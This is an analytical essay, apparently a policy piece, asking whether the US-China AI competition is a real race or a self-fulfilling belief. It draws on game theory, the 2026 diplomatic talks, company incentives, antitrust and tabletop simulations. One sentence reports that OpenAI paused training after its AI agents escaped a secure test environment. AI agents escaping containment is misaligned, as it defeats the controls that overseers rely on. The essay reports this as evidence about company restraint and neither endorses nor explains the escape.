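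State media write for an audience, so these readings may not match what Chinese leaders privately think. If they do, the United States has trouble showing that it wants restraint, as the theory of costly signals would predict. Washington gives up little by holding talks, so Chinese observers can attribute them to weakness or cunning as easily as to a wish for restraint. Export controls cost American companies money, but they signal hostility.

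Chinese officials also have reasons to fear American AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system, and named Claude and GPT as models that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws. ABC News also reported that China's top leaders want both faster AI development and better control of its risks. A government trying only to protect itself from American models could want strong models of its own, and Washington would see its efforts as racing.

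### The talks of 2026

The two governments made more progress on AI talks in 2026 than their rhetoric might suggest. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that the two countries set up a system to warn each other about AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

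During a state visit, Xi Jinping said at the White House on 24 September that China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign that Trump still opposed guardrails.

During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use this term. China's state news agency, Xinhua, called the subject artificial intelligence when it announced the same agreement in *China, U.S. agree to establish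 AI dialogue* (2026). Because the two governments' announcements used different terms for the same dialogue, their vocabulary is not a reliable guide to their aims.

The White House did not define an incident, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China seems to have wanted more detail. In October, a person involved in its negotiations told a commentator what China hoped for from the next round, and Yuyuan Tantian published the commentator's account as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would first discuss what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour amounts to a severe loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country failed to report one.

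On 11 November, Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that work on a new round of AI talks had begun, partly to prevent misunderstandings. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to tackle AI's security risks together and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must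 do before they release a system.

Xi's remarks are weak evidence that China prefers restraint. A country that is behind gains time if the country ahead slows down, so it has a reason to call for caution even if it doesn't prefer restraint. "Human control" may also mean something different to a government that worries about political rumours as well as losing control of AI. The negotiator's wish list is somewhat better evidence, because a government that didn't take loss of control seriously would have little reason to define it or to accept penalties for failing to report it. But neither government has agreed to slow down, and two governments determined to race would still want to hear about each other's accidents, since an escaped model could harm both.

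### What would show that a state had begun to race?

The strongest evidence that a country is racing would be its government sacrificing safety, money or other goals in a way that ordinary commerce would not explain. A fast-growing AI industry is not enough. The table applies four tests for such sacrifices to both countries.

| Possible sign of racing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The state pools computing power to train frontier models | No concerted move so far | Private companies control most of it |
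| The state puts access to the best chips ahead of other goals | Companies need approval to buy H200s | The state restricts sales to China, at a cost to American chipmakers |
| The state relaxes safety checks to save time | Officials still review models before public release | The Action Plan called for removing regulatory barriers |
| Developers stop sharing their best models | Many still publish weights | Leading companies keep weights private and withhold some models |

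On this evidence, the United States seems to be racing more than China is. This conclusion is tentative because the American companies are ahead and have more to protect, and a government may cut regulation because it dislikes regulation rather than to win a race. China's review of models may also do more to control political content than to prevent accidents, in which case keeping it would be weak evidence of concern for safety.

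Each sign could mislead on its own. Beijing might pool computing power to give universities cheap access, or approve H200 purchases as part of a trade deal. Alibaba might stop publishing its weights to earn more revenue, which Graylin reports it is already debating. But if Beijing took computing time from competing companies, gave it to one project, exempted that project from review and stopped its researchers from publishing, all of these together would make an observer fairly confident that China had begun to race. The observer would still not know whether China was racing to dominate the United States or because it believed that the United States was racing to dominate China.

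## Who promotes the belief in a race, and can the belief create one?

Since 2017, company heads, officials and lobbyists in the United States have warned of an AI race with China, often while asking for public money or lighter regulation. These warnings could help create such a race if they change American policy in ways that alarm Beijing and China begins to race in response.

### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

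Talk of an AI race started with a plan that China's State Council published in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored magazine article describing a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Much of this history comes from an article in Transformer that draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors.

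According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was just a sales pitch. By 2026 Beijing had made no concerted move to pool the computing power such a project would need, so the claim was probably false, though this does not show that Altman knew it was.

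Others went on to cite the same rival in support of quite different requests.

| Date | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the US Senate | Chinese companies would get ahead if America restricted uses such as facial recognition | Fewer restrictions |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans" | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment |
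| 2024 | The campaign website stopsb1047.com | A California safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| January 2025 | Scale AI | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan for winning |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | The Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" | More data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
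| August 2025 | Leading the Future, a campaign fund | Some policies would "enable China to gain global AI superiority" | Election of candidates who favour the industry |

Several of these speakers had a direct stake. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the 2021 commission, and many of its members came from the industry. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website against SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission, including at least once in support of each proposal.

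Politicians of both parties made similar arguments. Arbel and Tokson quote the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who said that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. They also quote the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere. In November 2024, the top recommendation of a congressional commission on China was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission had based this recommendation on "threadbare evidence". Samm Sacks told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that anyone could get something done by attaching the word China to it.

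By the summer of 2026, some of the companies had changed their message. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the July letter asking for tools to slow development, though Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described him as trying to take both sides of the debate. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman and Musk. President Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. If that were true, moving fast would have little downside to weigh against the benefits of winning.

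Trump's later statements varied in tone. On 24 September he claimed that China shared his wish to leave superintelligence as it was, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In early November he seemed more open to safety rules, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). But on 19 November he warned that robust regulation would stifle the industry, days after his government had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). AI companies had earlier used the same argument against a slowdown, though several of their leaders had since come to want one.

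### Do the speakers' interests make the claim false?

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology lobby with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats and had both privileged information and a narrow interest in confrontation. Technology companies' positions tend to match their business interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which sells models that compete with Chinese ones, supports restrictions on the chips that Chinese developers need.

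But people can profit from a true claim. If a company would warn about China whether or not China was racing, its warning is no evidence either way, and a listener should look at what China is doing instead.

Many of those who give the warning probably believe it. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, reads the early writings of Amodei and Altman as showing a deep conviction that the winner will take all. The Biden officials who restricted chip sales had no obvious commercial reason to do so, and some had worried about AI for years. Jason Matheny, who was involved, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake", later started an investment fund that now manages over $1.5 billion. The fund suggests that he sincerely expects AI to grow fast, but it is weak evidence of whether he is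 right about China, because its holdings in energy, chips and data centres would gain from an AI boom with or without a Chinese rival.

The critics have ties of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two research groups that helped shape Biden's policy. The Chinese government benefits if Americans decide that their own companies invented the race. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, points out that the government already blames American restrictions on a "cold war mentality".

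He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications that use the phrase "AI cold war", along with major policy documents. They found that the idea has some basis. Most advances in AI have both civilian and military uses, and the US and Chinese armed forces are investing in them. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI aims at "decisive superiority on the battlefield", and China's army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". Some critics of the phrase accept that it reflects genuine security concerns. Because He and Heeks selected works that use the phrase, their review can't show how widespread these views are.

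Competition over weapons, chips and customers would therefore exist whatever people called it. The narrower belief that China is sacrificing safety to reach AGI first is doubtful. Speakers often support this belief with evidence of the broader competition, such as Chinese military spending, but China might well spend that money even if its leaders had never heard of AGI.

### How a false belief can make itself true

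In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. His best-known example is a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is failing and all withdraw their money. He also described two nations that are convinced war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the expectation of war helps cause one.

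Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the idea to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is seriously racing, partly because the description could start a race. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", another word for a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Applied to the United States and China, the process would have four steps:

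1. Americans wrongly believe that China is racing to AGI, and say so.
2. To stay ahead, their government restricts China's access to chips and loosens its own safety rules.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States means to dominate them, and speed up.
4. Americans take the faster Chinese effort as proof that they were right, and go further.

The model by Abraham and colleagues shows how the third step could change the game. In the earlier case, where China gains only 0.2 by racing alone, suppose it values first place at 10 and second place at 9. If rushing lowers its payoff by 1, China prefers mutual restraint. Then American export controls convince China that a winning United States would share very little, so that second place is worth only 2. The gain from racing rises to 1.6, which exceeds the loss from rushing, and China would now race even if the United States held back. The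 American belief that China had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma was wrong at first, but it is now correct if the United States really would withhold the technology.

China might also start to race out of fear alone, without any change in its payoffs. If second place were still worth 9 to it, it would race once it thought the United States was less than 20 percent likely to hold back. Americans would then be right that China was racing, but they would still misunderstand what it wanted.

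The difference affects what could end the race. In a self-confirming equilibrium, a false belief about the rival survives because nobody tests it, and reliable evidence of the rival's aims could correct it. The same is true if China races only out of fear. But if American policy has changed China's payoffs, accurate information will only confirm that China wants to race. The United States would have to change the payoffs back, for instance by credibly promising to share what it builds.

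A government that fears losing a race might try to stop the leader instead of racing. Werner points out that Chinese leaders might do this if they believed that coming second meant permanent subjection and doubted that they could catch up. They could disrupt the production of advanced chips, much of which takes place in Taiwan. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. A false belief in a race could thus lead to a war over chips even if China never raced to AGI.

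### How much of the chain has happened?

There is good evidence that the belief affected American policy. In 2021 the commission recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Matheny worked for the commission before he joined the White House. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to a fear that China would misuse AGI if it were first to build it.

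However, officials said at the time that the purpose was to cut off chips that power China's military modernisation and surveillance, as well as its broader economy (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025). Transformer reports that important members of the administration became much more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. A government worried about Chinese weapons might well have restricted chips even if nobody had mentioned AGI.

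The effect of race talk on safety rules is harder to determine. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but he objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that it never became law. So the race argument does not always succeed, and when the people using it do get their way, they have usually made other arguments too. A survey experiment could isolate the argument's effect on public opinion by describing the same safety rule to two random groups and mentioning China to only one, but it would not show what influences a governor or a senator.

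The evidence that American policy has made Chinese leaders more afraid is mostly indirect. Beijing has accused Washington of "containment" and vowed to counter it, but a government might say this about any trade restriction it disliked. The headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) says the two countries "each see the other as the problem". The theory predicts this, but one would also expect it of two rivals with a real conflict. Only private records could show whether the controls changed what China's leaders expect to happen if they come second.

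Chinese policy has responded to the chip controls. Werner lists restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund announced in May 2024. Chinese developers also adapted. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek learned to use computing power efficiently and built its V3 and R1 models with H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier American rules.

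These responses look more like a drive for independence than a race to AGI. The $47.5 billion fund was also China's third such fund in a decade, and the first two came before the 2022 controls. American policy may have expanded a programme that would have existed anyway. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points to possible signs of a broader change, including the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. A country might take either step to protect and expand an important industry, even if it were unwilling to neglect safety to reach AGI first.

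The United States then relaxed some of its controls, which offers a rough test of whether they were the main reason for China's drive to make its own chips. In December 2025 it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for 25 percent of the sales, and in January 2026 it began judging licence applications for advanced chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*. If the controls had been the main reason, these changes should have weakened the drive. Instead, Beijing made companies get approval before buying H200s. China may always have wanted independence, or it may have learned from the earlier controls not to rely on a supplier that could change its mind. The new American limits of November 2026 will have made that caution look sounder.

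Export controls can also make a rival more eager to race but less able to. If the controls make Chinese leaders want AGI more but leave them fewer chips to build it with, an observer who looks only at China's progress will underestimate the effect on its leaders' aims. Supporters of the controls think the loss of ability matters more. Critics answer that the controls keep American chips out of China, which guarantees Chinese chipmakers a captive market and helps them improve. The two sides disagree about how fast China can advance, so settling their dispute would not show whether the controls had made China want to race.

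The fourth step, in which Americans take China's response as proof, has at least one clear example. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks said that R1 showed the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 did show that a Chinese company was closer to the frontier than many Americans had thought, but not that the Chinese state was racing to AGI. Its efficiency was also partly a response to American controls.

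The evidence for a self-fulfilling contest over chips is therefore stronger than the evidence for a self-fulfilling race to AGI. The US and Chinese governments also have not acted as though a race ruled out cooperation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to set minimum safeguards for AI, although the United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before they met. A single report of a vague agreement is weak evidence of restraint. Still, belief in a race can give governments a reason to negotiate, because there is little point in agreeing to slow down if nobody thinks anyone is racing.

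### A race at home

Talk of China could also speed up AI development without affecting China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. If these companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, the government could end it with a large enough fine for racing. But if officials refuse to impose one because they think it would let China win, the companies stay in the dilemma.

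Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that outrunning a rival matters more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. The reasoning can take effect without any Chinese response, as long as officials accept it. Those officials would also find it hard to notice if they were wrong, because American companies would keep racing one another and their haste would look like the result of foreign competition.

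## Do AI companies face the dilemma they describe?

American AI companies would have reasons to race one another even if nobody in Washington talked about China. Those reasons are easier to check than a government's aims because companies have sales, investors and contracts, and some of the figures are public. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the filing that describes an American company's finances and risks before it sells shares to the public.

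### What a company loses by holding back

A company that keeps a finished model off the market for several months still sells its older models, so at first it loses only the customers who leave for something better and the new ones it would have won. But the leading American companies have models of nearly equal capability, so those customers can go to a competitor.

Contracts for computing power make a long delay more serious, because the company has to pay whether or not it has a new product. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Its cash would cover about a sixth of that, and the rest has to come from future sales or new investors. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it managed "closing the loop", which means having its AI build the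 next generation of AI. By its own account, then, a long pause in that work would threaten the business.

Investors have less control over Anthropic than over most companies because its founders hold a special share that largely lets them run it. Shareholders could not easily stop the founders from giving up profit for safety, but they could refuse to provide more money.

A company that stopped building the most capable models might lose researchers who want to work on them, but it might also keep some who would otherwise leave because of the race. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, in The Times of Israel, reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A caption published with Thorbecke (2026), *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes pressure at both companies from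 employees who reportedly feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

A company that falls behind may also lose influence over the rules. Amodei thinks a leading company can do more than a follower to move others towards better practices. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a handful of powerful labs from one country would set the standards for everyone (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

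### What happened when companies did hold back

In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model for extra safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the weights back once people had downloaded them. OpenAI released it about four weeks later. Chinese companies published strong open models in the meantime, but OpenAI probably lost little from the delay because it made its money from closed models. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had a model as capable. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else but could still use the model internally.

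The most informative case was an involuntary suspension. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. CBS News reported in *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* that the government lifted the controls after a dispute lasting weeks. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, puts the suspension at twenty days. Because Anthropic did not choose the timing, the case is closer to an experiment than a delay that a company times to suit itself.

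Anthropic seems to have kept its position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in mid-September that Anthropic was winning the race and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, which began around the time the suspension ended, but Mowshowitz expected it to pick up again. But the three-week suspension was much shorter than the delays that safety work might need, and the government later restricted OpenAI's models too, which gave customers less reason to switch.

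In all three cases the company withheld a model from customers without having to stop its research. A company whose AI helps build the next model can delay a release and keep racing, and the secrecy may slow its imitators. The small losses from these delays are therefore little evidence of how much a company would lose by slowing the research itself.

### Which game do these costs produce?

A simple model shows why the kind of loss matters. Take two companies and measure every payoff against a mutual race, so that P is 0. Holding back costs a company *G* in slower growth, whatever its rival does. If only one company holds back, a further amount *L* passes from it to its rival as customers switch. If both hold back, each gains *D* from the reduced danger. Assume, as Abraham and colleagues did for countries, that restraint by one side alone makes nobody safer. Then

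R = *D* − *G*, T = *L*, P = 0 and S = −*G* − *L*.

With *G* = 2 and *L* = 6, the game depends on how much the companies value the reduction in danger.

| *D* | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −1 | 0 | −8 | Deadlock |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 0 | −8 | Stag hunt |

The companies are in a stag hunt if *D* exceeds *G* + *L*, and in a deadlock if *D* is less than *G*. If *D* is between *G* and *G* + *L*, they are in the prisoner's dilemma that many of them describe. A short joint delay is more likely to be a stag hunt than a long one if *G* grows quickly with the length of the delay, as it would for a company that has to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power.

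*D* counts only the harm that the company's leaders care about or would have to pay for. A catastrophe would mostly harm other people, so a company that cared only about profit could be in a deadlock even if the public would gain enormously from a slowdown. Liability would increase *D* by making the company pay for more of the harm. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation.

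### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

Altman used a version of this argument before OpenAI existed. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public through a lawsuit, he wrote that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

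The argument has four premises. The first two are that somebody else would build the technology at about the same time, and that they would be less careful. The third is that the company, by taking part, makes that builder either less likely to get there first or more careful. The fourth is that this benefit outweighs any danger the company adds, for instance by making its rivals hurry.

Suppose that only one company will reach superintelligence first. If a careful company wins, the chance of disaster is 10 percent, and if one of its rivals wins, it is 20 percent. The careful company would have a 25 percent chance of winning, but its presence would raise the risk from its rivals by *a* percentage points. If it stays out, the overall risk is 20 percent. If it takes part, the risk in percent is

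0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (20 + *a*) = 17.5 + 0.75*a*.

Joining the race makes the world safer only if *a* is below about 3.3, so a company can be twice as safe as its rivals and still increase the danger by joining.

Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which would make *a* positive. But he also thinks that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers, which would make *a* negative if that effect is stronger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the better practices don't make up for the race to superintelligence. The case for joining the race depends heavily on *a*, which nobody has measured.

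The first premise can be true of every company at once. If four companies have nearly equal models, each can truthfully say that the technology would arrive without it. But at most one of them can be more careful than all the others, so if all four claim to be, at least three are wrong. They may well be sincere, since a company knows its own precautions better than its rivals', and one may be best at keeping out hackers while another tests most thoroughly for deception. The weaker claim that *some* rival is less careful can be true of every company except the least careful one.

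All four companies could be right if the careless builder were outside the group, for example in an authoritarian state. That would be a reason for the group to stay ahead, but it would not show that any one member was needed. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of China.

Even when the argument is sound, it gives a company no reason to refuse a joint slowdown that also binds careless builders. A company that relies on the argument should welcome enforceable limits on everyone.

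### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies asked for something like that on 12 September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call for slower development. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported it, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to the competing AI labs, so it would lose orders in a slowdown, but it doesn't have to fear that a rival lab will overtake it.

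Altman described a modest change in which AI progress would stay rapid but be slower than it could be, because he thought safety measures were worth their significant costs. Everything in Amodei's plan depended on coordination except the embedded outside evaluators. Mowshowitz found the same condition in the S-1, where the company presents pacing as something the whole industry must do. In November Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on the danger rather than on what rivals do, but Amodei and his colleagues would themselves judge whether the condition had been met.

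Companies had already accounted for rivals in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions their models require. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. The new policy provides for a delay if Anthropic judges both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

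The leading company loses the least by delaying, so this condition makes the promise easier to keep. But it would also let four companies carry on if each believed it was slightly behind. OpenAI's clause could also spread a failure, since one careless release might permit a second company to relax its safeguards and give a third a reason to follow. On the other hand, a player in a stag hunt would offer exactly this kind of promise, one that depends on what rivals do, and an unconditional promise might bankrupt the company that kept it.

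### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The two positions are partly compatible, because OpenAI can add safety tests on its own, but the waiver would matter if the companies wanted to agree on how fast to develop AI.

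On 18 September, six days after the leaders' statements, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs also cited the July letter from AI company employees as an early sign of coordination, according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

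A legal rule of this kind lowers R but not the other three payoffs, because it penalises only restraint that the companies have agreed on. In the stag hunt above, R was 8 and T was 6. American law triples the damages in private antitrust cases. If an agreement to hold back carried a 10 percent chance of damages of 10, tripled to 30, the expected cost would be 3. R would fall to 5, below T, and the companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma. This would happen even if the companies trusted each other completely and were all right about the danger from AI.

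The companies may overestimate the legal risk, so some of the loss may exist only in their believed payoffs. But some of it is real, since a company has to pay lawyers even if it wins. Regulators could correct an exaggerated fear by issuing guidance. Removing a real liability would take an exemption, or a law that required every company to slow down, so that they wouldn't need an agreement with their rivals.

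Opponents of an exemption have good reason for caution. When companies agree to compete less, they often do so to save money or raise prices, and AI companies could save a great deal by training new models less often. In the simple model, *G* would then be negative, and the companies would prefer a joint slowdown to a mutual race even if the slowdown made nobody safer. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and Gomez argued that commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

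### Sincere or convenient?

A company that prefers mutual restraint has the same reason to praise it in public as a company that would cheat, just as the senators in Plous's surveys had reason to praise disarmament. Karpf points out that the company asking for a slowdown was ahead and preparing to sell shares. But a slowdown could help either the leader, by freezing the ranking, or a follower, by giving it time to catch up, so a company's position in the race is weak evidence of whether it is sincere.

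What a company gives up is better evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that it sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice because of circumstances. He also found that the S-1 played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The filing is in one way more credible than an essay, because a company can be liable for misleading investors, but lawyers also write such documents to protect the company.

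OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices about selling shares. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, citing the work needed on safety and alignment. Anthropic went ahead, and *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) took this as a sign of how far Amodei's concern went. But a listing raises money, and postponing one does not slow research. In late September, OpenAI paused training for the second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. This is stronger evidence of restraint because it interrupted the work itself, though a company that cared only about its own interests might also pause training to fix a security failure.

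Anthropic's embedded evaluators could make its later promises easier to check. Karpf objects that bank examiners, whom Amodei took as his model, work because the government can impose serious penalties. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has also begun to apply a 14-day version of the "speed limit" on self-improving AI that it wants written into law. Such a limit is stronger evidence of the company's preferences the more it delays work that the company says it needs to survive.

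Some steps towards cooperation would require little sacrifice and still show good faith. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Their failure to agree on something so limited suggests that a deal on the pace of AI development would be much harder. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that the United States start with a larger sacrifice by pausing AI research to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

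### How companies behave in simulated races

Researchers can watch people play AI companies in a game, but they can't watch the companies' private meetings. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, teams represent governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu as they compete to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. An independent interviewer asked the three senior facilitators which patterns had recurred.

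The companies generally ended up racing each other, and they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Cooperation was hard and usually happened only when governments stepped in, by partnering with companies in the United States or nationalising them in China. When players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, although a single winner had been expected.

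These findings rest on what three people remembered, and the players had no real money or jobs at stake. The designers also built the game to resemble a race and to teach people about catastrophic risks, so the races that developed are unsurprising. The contrast between what companies told governments and what they did is more informative, because the players chose what to say. If real companies behave similarly, a government would learn more from how they divide staff and computing power between safety and capabilities than from their public support for a slowdown.

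## Does a race that rests on mistaken beliefs count as structural risk?

Many people have run AI companies in Intelligence Rising, and their companies generally ended up racing. When a bad outcome recurs no matter who is in charge, researchers look for its cause in the situation and call the danger structural. It is less clear whether that label fits a race in which the players have misjudged the prize, the danger or one another, because they are responding to a situation that is partly imaginary.

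### Where the idea came from

The idea of structural risk comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly divided the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which someone uses it unethically. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's carelessness or a criminal's act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts also to ask how a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives, and how those incentives affect its use. Before the First World War, for example, interlocking railway schedules forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some scholars think this helped cause the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

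They argued that in many such situations, the level of risk would stay about the same even if one person or organisation behaved differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

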